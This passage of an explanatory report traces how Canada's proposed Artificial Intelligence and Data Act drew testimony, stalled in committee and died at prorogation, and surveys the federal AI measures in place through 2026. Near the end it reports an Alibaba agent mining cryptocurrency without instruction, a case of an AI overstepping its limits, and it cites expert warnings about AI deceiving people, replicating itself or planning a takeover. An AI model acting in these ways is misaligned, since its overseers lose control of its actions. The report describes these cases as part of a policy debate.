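Bailey had stronger objections to particular rules. He said that a threshold based on model size would encourage companies to stay just below it, and that smaller models could do some of the same harm. Soofi S, the efficient German model that would have fallen under the first brief's lower compute line, supports his second point. He also suspected large technology companies of stoking fear so that regulation would shut out smaller competitors. Licensing can have that effect. The group's proposal reduced that risk by exempting most AI, but its criteria could still have covered small open-source developers.

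He found the minister's schedule too broad as well. Scale AI had funded 15 health projects, including some for scheduling operating rooms, and the schedule now classed all of health care as high-impact. According to Champagne's guide to the amendments, low-risk uses would need only minimal safeguards. But a company with a scheduling tool would still have had to assess it, test it, keep records and write a manual.

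### Supporters who wanted a different bill

Gillian Hadfield agreed with Bailey about the health category and with Tessari L'Allié about the stakes. She wanted Parliament to pass AIDA soon and extend it to systemic risks. She also proposed a mandatory registry of large models. Developers would disclose each model's size, capabilities and training data to the government, which would keep the information confidential.

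She disliked that the minister, to satisfy business, had moved detailed requirements from future regulations into the Act. This gave companies more certainty but made the rules harder to update. She instead proposed "safe harbours", which are temporary guidelines that protect a company from legal consequences if it follows them. She also suggested that the government license private regulators to check AI systems. She warned that the group's proposed commission would give too little weight to AI's benefits if it were responsible only for preventing harm.

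The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila AI institute in Montreal and co-chair of the federal government's advisory committee on AI, testified on 5 February. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024), he thought superhuman AI could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He therefore thought it better to pass an imperfect law that regulators could adapt than to accept a long delay. He wanted a registry to take effect as soon as the Act passed, without waiting for the full regulations.

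Bengio's other proposals were close to the group's. He asked members to add national security and societal threats to the high-impact list, such as AI systems helping to design weapons, deceiving people or replicating themselves. He also proposed that developers have to demonstrate a system's safety before they finish training it. He argued that this would put the burden of proof on companies with billions to spend instead of on taxpayers.

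Rick Perkins, a Conservative vice-chair of the committee, asked Bengio whether the general-purpose category was too wide, giving the example of a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Bengio defended the category. The government's wording supports him, since it covered only systems designed or adapted for use "in many fields and for many purposes", which would exclude the company's system.

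Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, came closest to the first brief's moratorium. In his testimony, he recommended that Parliament forbid developers from building models above a certain level of computing power until they could prove that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. Like the group, he wanted the Act to cover open-source models and research. The government's text contained no similar ban.

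Agreement was wider about the regulator. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, wanted a commissioner fully independent of ISED, with the power to impose penalties. She argued that the same department should not both fund an industry and police it. The group made the same complaint, although Tessari L'Allié was more willing to leave the regulator in ISED if Parliament supervised it.

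### Start again, or align with others

Some critics thought that no amendment could fix the bill. Perkins told the January panel that many witnesses wanted the committee to defeat AIDA and start over. In September 2023, before the amendments and the first brief, civil society groups and experts had raised "serious concerns" with the minister in OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023).

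Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, also wanted a fresh start. He argued that talk of existential harm suited the industry because it distracted legislators from present problems such as surveillance and misinformation. If members had only a few hours for AIDA, discussing hypothetical superintelligence did leave less time for people whom hiring software had treated unfairly. But the group's proposals did not require a choice between the two, because both of its briefs kept AIDA's duties for systems that make decisions about jobs and services and would have placed the strongest new duties on other systems. The deeper disagreement was about delay. Balsillie thought a bad law would do more damage than a late one, while Tessari L'Allié and Bengio expected AI to change too much in the meantime.

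Business groups had different reasons for caution. Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, raised concerns about the burden on companies and the need to match rules in other countries. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked for more opportunities to comment on the amendments and objected that the committee had allowed only five hearings on AIDA after their release. But Nicole Janssen, who co-led the AI company AltaML, called the bill "both necessary and a solid step in the right direction".

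The case for aligning Canada's rules with those of other countries is strong for ordinary products, because a small market gains little by making foreign companies redesign them. Bailey warned that those companies might stop serving Canada. That argument was harder to apply to frontier AI in early 2024, when the European Union had not yet given its AI Act final approval and the United States was relying mainly on an executive order. Champagne had tried to follow the European text, including its focus on systems that reach the market. AIGS Canada called that focus "a key weakness" and told the committee not to copy it.

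## What became of the bill, and does Canada now have rules for frontier AI?

INDU never voted on any part of AIDA. On 8 April 2024, five weeks after AIGS Canada's second brief, the committee began clause-by-clause study, the stage at which members vote on amendments and then on each clause. Members had to finish the privacy statutes, which came first in the bill, before reaching AIDA, and they never did. Canada still has no law written for frontier AI.

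### Stuck on clause 2

The government evidently expected AIDA to pass. On 7 April it had announced C$5.1 million for the office of the AI and Data Commissioner, a post that only AIDA could create. The committee had set aside April and May for the bill.

The first meeting began with a motion from the Conservative MP Brad Vis to hold four meetings on Canada's weak productivity, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, asked whether Vis wanted to delay the bill, and Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois said he was sure Vis did. Members defeated the motion by seven votes to four. The chair then postponed clause 1, the short title, as the rules require, and called clause 2, which contained the entire Consumer Privacy Protection Act.

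Members were still on clause 2 when they paused the study. They did so on 29 May, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, an unofficial record of Canadian AI policy. The main obstacle was the proposed privacy tribunal. One member told officials that no other privacy regime had such a body, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The Liberals wanted to keep the tribunal, but the opposition parties together could outvote them six to five.

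The study resumed in late September with little hope of progress. At the 26 September meeting, the chair, Joël Lightbound, welcomed the department's officials and said he doubted anyone would ask them a question. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, members first debated the release of documents about a federal clean-technology fund, then returned to clause 2, where Rick Perkins was trying to change one of his own party's amendments.

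The meeting ended with members arguing over who was to blame for the bill's delay. Champagne had told reporters the day before that the opposition had spent more than a year slowing the bill down. Turnbull conceded that the committee had reached an impasse on the tribunal but denied there had been a filibuster. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party said the government's members had been delaying the bill. He wanted to save the privacy provisions, and thought it was probably "logistically not even possible" to get the AI part through the committee and the Senate before the Parliament ended.

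Under a proposed timetable, the committee would have returned to the bill on 21 October and continued without interruption until it finished. Instead, the committee confirmed on 21 November that the study would stay paused until at least February 2025, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*. Neither the minister's amendments to AIDA nor any of the changes AIGS Canada had asked for came to a vote.

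### The end of the session

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General agreed to his request to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session and any unfinished government bills. To become law, such a bill normally has to start again and pass three readings in each house, as the law firm Blakes explains in *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament*.

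The House could still have voted to reinstate the bill at the stage it had reached. Fasken's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025) described the chances of this as remote, and Bill C-27 as unlikely to return unchanged because of the controversy over AIDA, despite broad agreement on the need for privacy reform. The House had no chance to decide because Mark Carney, who had replaced Trudeau, called an election on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return. The Liberals won and did not bring AIDA back.

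### Why did it fail?

Prorogation ended AIDA along with many other bills, but it does not explain why AIDA was still in committee more than two and a half years after its introduction, or why the same party dropped it after winning an election.

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, blames the way the government introduced the bill. AIDA "just appeared on the scene" in June 2022 with no public consultation beforehand, she told INDU in March 2026 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 027*, 2026). ISED's companion document came nine months later, after misconceptions had spread. By then ChatGPT had also appeared, which the bill was not designed to handle. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* also criticises the lack of consultation, and adds that many people were surprised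 to find an AI law inside a privacy bill.

This explains the slow start well. The government held its hundreds of meetings after it had written the bill, then had to redraft much of AIDA, and nearly 22 months passed between the bill's introduction and the first clause-by-clause meeting. It is a weaker explanation for what happened next, because the dispute that took up 2024 was about a privacy tribunal.

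Michael Geist, a law professor at the same university, told the committee two weeks after Scassa that Bill C-27 "always felt like a rushed response" to pressure to do something about AI. He added that it largely copied the European approach, which had failed to win broad support (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 029* (2026)). The draft did look rushed. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) calls it light on necessary details, and Barry Sookman, a Toronto technology lawyer, had objected to how much it left for the cabinet to write. Geist's comparison with Europe fits the minister's 2023 amendments better than the original text, which had no list of high-impact uses and no bans.

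International attitudes toward AI regulation shifted too late to explain the bill's death. The bill had been stuck in INDU since the previous spring, and Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the previous administration's main order on AI two weeks after the prorogation. The shift may help to explain why Carney's government did not revive AIDA.

Joining AI to privacy in one bill probably did the most damage. It put AIDA behind a long privacy statute that the parties disagreed on, in a committee where both sides had reasons to stall. A separate bill might have reached a vote, though the opposition majority could have defeated it. The hasty drafting mattered more afterwards, because it left few people who wanted to revive that text.

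### A minister for AI, and a lighter touch

In May 2025 Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. In a speech the next month, Solomon said the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. By March 2026 Scassa thought it was clear that AIDA would not return.

She also warned the committee against concluding that Canada had no rules for AI, which 92% of Canadians believed, according to a KPMG survey. Privacy, competition and human rights law already apply to AI, and regulators have published a good deal of guidance, though much of that guidance is voluntary and hard to find. None of the measures she listed was designed to stop a developer from building or releasing a model with dangerous capabilities.

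The main federal measures that survived AIDA or followed it do not fill that gap:

| Measure | Status | What it requires of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code for generative AI | Published September 2023 | Nothing, unless they choose to sign |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Opened November 2024 | Nothing; it does research |
| "AI for All" strategy | Published June 2026 | Nothing; it is government policy |
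| Bill C-34, on social media | In committee on 5 December 2026 | Would regulate chatbots, mainly to protect children |
| Bill C-36, on privacy | Introduced June 2026 | Would regulate personal data and automated decisions |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signed November 2026 | Political commitments from the companies that signed |

Champagne launched the voluntary code as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. Companies that sign it promise to assess the risks of their systems, including malicious use, and to test the systems for weaknesses. These commitments are relevant to catastrophic risk, but the code sets no penalty for breaking them.

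The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), has C$50 million over five years to study the risks of advanced AI and work with similar bodies abroad. In October 2026 Solomon renewed a partnership on AI security with the United Kingdom, whose own institute tests leading models, according to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Canadian institute is the measure closest to AIGS Canada's concerns, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model or withdraw one.

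To prepare its AI strategy, the government held a 30-day consultation in October 2025 that drew about 11,000 submissions. It published the raw responses and used AI to help summarise them. Geist credited it for publishing the responses but told INDU that the summaries felt like "what we want you to think we heard" reports. Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc MP, noted that people could answer the online survey more than once, and that bots could have answered it too. Under the resulting strategy, "AI for All", the government can direct public money and announce future laws, but it needs legislation to compel a private developer to make a model safe.

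### Two bills on other subjects

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would affect companies such as OpenAI more directly. It would create a regulator to oversee safety measures on social media and AI chatbots, particularly those that children use; the regulator could bar under-16s from services that refuse to comply (Ahmed, 2026, *MP Vince Gasparro leads roundtable on Bill C-34*). Calls to include chatbots had grown after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which raised questions about when OpenAI bans users and when it reports them to the police.

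Like AIDA, the bill leaves important questions to regulations. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, complains that there are dozens of these and that the bill relies on a Digital Safety Commission that does not yet exist. During the House debate, the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited the government's estimate that setting up the regulator and its rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. The identity and culture minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill before the heritage committee at the start of December, and members were still studying it on 5 December, when MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) appeared. Even if the bill passes, its regulator will deal with online harm to children and will not check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

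Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026 to replace the federal privacy law for business. It would set fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue and give people rights over automated decisions about them. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the bill is not expected to take effect until about 2030. C-36 revives much of the purpose of the privacy half of C-27. It would apply to a frontier developer that handled Canadians' personal data, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

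### The Paris Call

Canada's government has gone further on AI in its diplomacy than in its laws. In September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). Solomon described the government's approach to AI safety as "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija's *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026)).

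On 9 November Canada signed the Paris Call with France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It names cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and "loss of control". By signing, the government endorsed concerns that AIDA never mentioned and that are close to those in the first brief's top tier.

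The declaration is not a law. Its signatories promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, but Canada has given no authority the legal power to set such standards for frontier models. AIDA's regulator might eventually have taken on that role, because the 2023 amendments would have let the cabinet add duties for general-purpose systems.

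### What Tessari L'Allié asked for in 2026

Tessari L'Allié testified before three Commons committees in 2026, and his requests became more urgent during the year. On 26 January he presented his group's latest white paper, *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (October 2025), to the ethics committee. He asked the government to treat AI as a crisis on the scale of COVID, lead talks towards a global treaty, make the country more resilient, and consult the public on its future with AI.

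This plan relied less on new laws than the 2023 brief did. He told members that the paper did not openly call for much new regulation, because a good rule for today's AI "may be out of date by next month". He advised them to start with simple measures such as banning deepfakes and labelling AI content, and to give existing regulators more money. He still wanted to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities, and referred members to his AIDA recommendations for the details (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence, Number 024* (2026)).

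Six weeks later, on 9 March, he asked INDU for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer on their own. He said a jump in capabilities over the previous few weeks had produced the kind of system his group had warned about in 2024. His examples included hackers who had used Anthropic's Claude Code to steal data on more than 100 million people from Mexican government systems, and an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that had mined cryptocurrency without being told to. He also wanted Ottawa to monitor agents on Canadian networks and prepare ways to shut them down.

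The two incidents support different parts of his case. In the Mexican theft, people used a powerful tool to commit a crime, while the Alibaba agent pursued something its developers had not asked for. Neither incident showed a system that people could not stop. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who had led Anthropic's alignment evaluation team, told the same hearing that safety measures were adequate for now because current models could not plan a long-term takeover. But he thought models that could do so would probably arrive within six to 18 months, a period that ends in September 2027.

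A moratorium would have been hard to apply. Tessari L'Allié himself told the science committee that companies were buying extra computers so that each employee could run several agents. Banning the whole latest generation of AI models would have taken away tools that businesses were already using, much as the first brief's compute threshold would have covered GPT-4. A rule based on the brief's list of dangerous capabilities would have been narrower.

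His view of public consultation had also changed. In 2023 the group wanted developers to consult the public before releasing a system. In March 2026 he still favoured broad consultation about jobs, but said that on safety the government needed to "act first to protect the public and explain later", because there was no time.

When asked at INDU about protecting Canadians' data, he said his group broadly supported what had been in Bill C-27 and that Canada should at least match Europe. He told the science committee that AIDA was "probably the last chance" to get something in place before AI became smarter than people. He argued that an ordinary bill would now be too slow and that any new law would have to let a regulator write rules almost weekly. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release, as for cars, and a stronger AI Safety Institute with a mandate to monitor autonomous agents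 (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Science and Research*).

### Did the government take the group's advice?

AIGS Canada says the government adopted the top recommendations of the group's 2023 and 2024 white papers. At the March parliamentary hearing, Ste-Marie recalled the group's 2024 recommendations to INDU and asked whether there had been progress. The group's director, Tessari L'Allié, was more modest, saying there had been "some baby steps in the right direction" and naming the AI Safety Institute and the minister's talks with industry.

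The claim is most convincing on safety research, because the government did create and fund an institute. It also appointed a minister for AI, but that falls short of the central agency the 2023 paper proposed, and Scassa was still asking for a national coordinating body in March 2026. Canada has joined several international declarations, though the Paris Call was a French initiative and the treaty talks that the group wants Canada to lead have not begun. A 30-day online consultation is a limited form of national conversation. The 2023 paper also asked for AI legislation, but Parliament has passed none aimed at frontier systems.

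Even where the government did what the group recommended, the group may not have been the reason. Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes in November 2023, months before Canada did, and Bengio was pressing for action on the same risks. The consultation is a more direct test of the group's influence, and Tessari L'Allié told the science committee that its official summary had broadly not reflected the group's recommendations.
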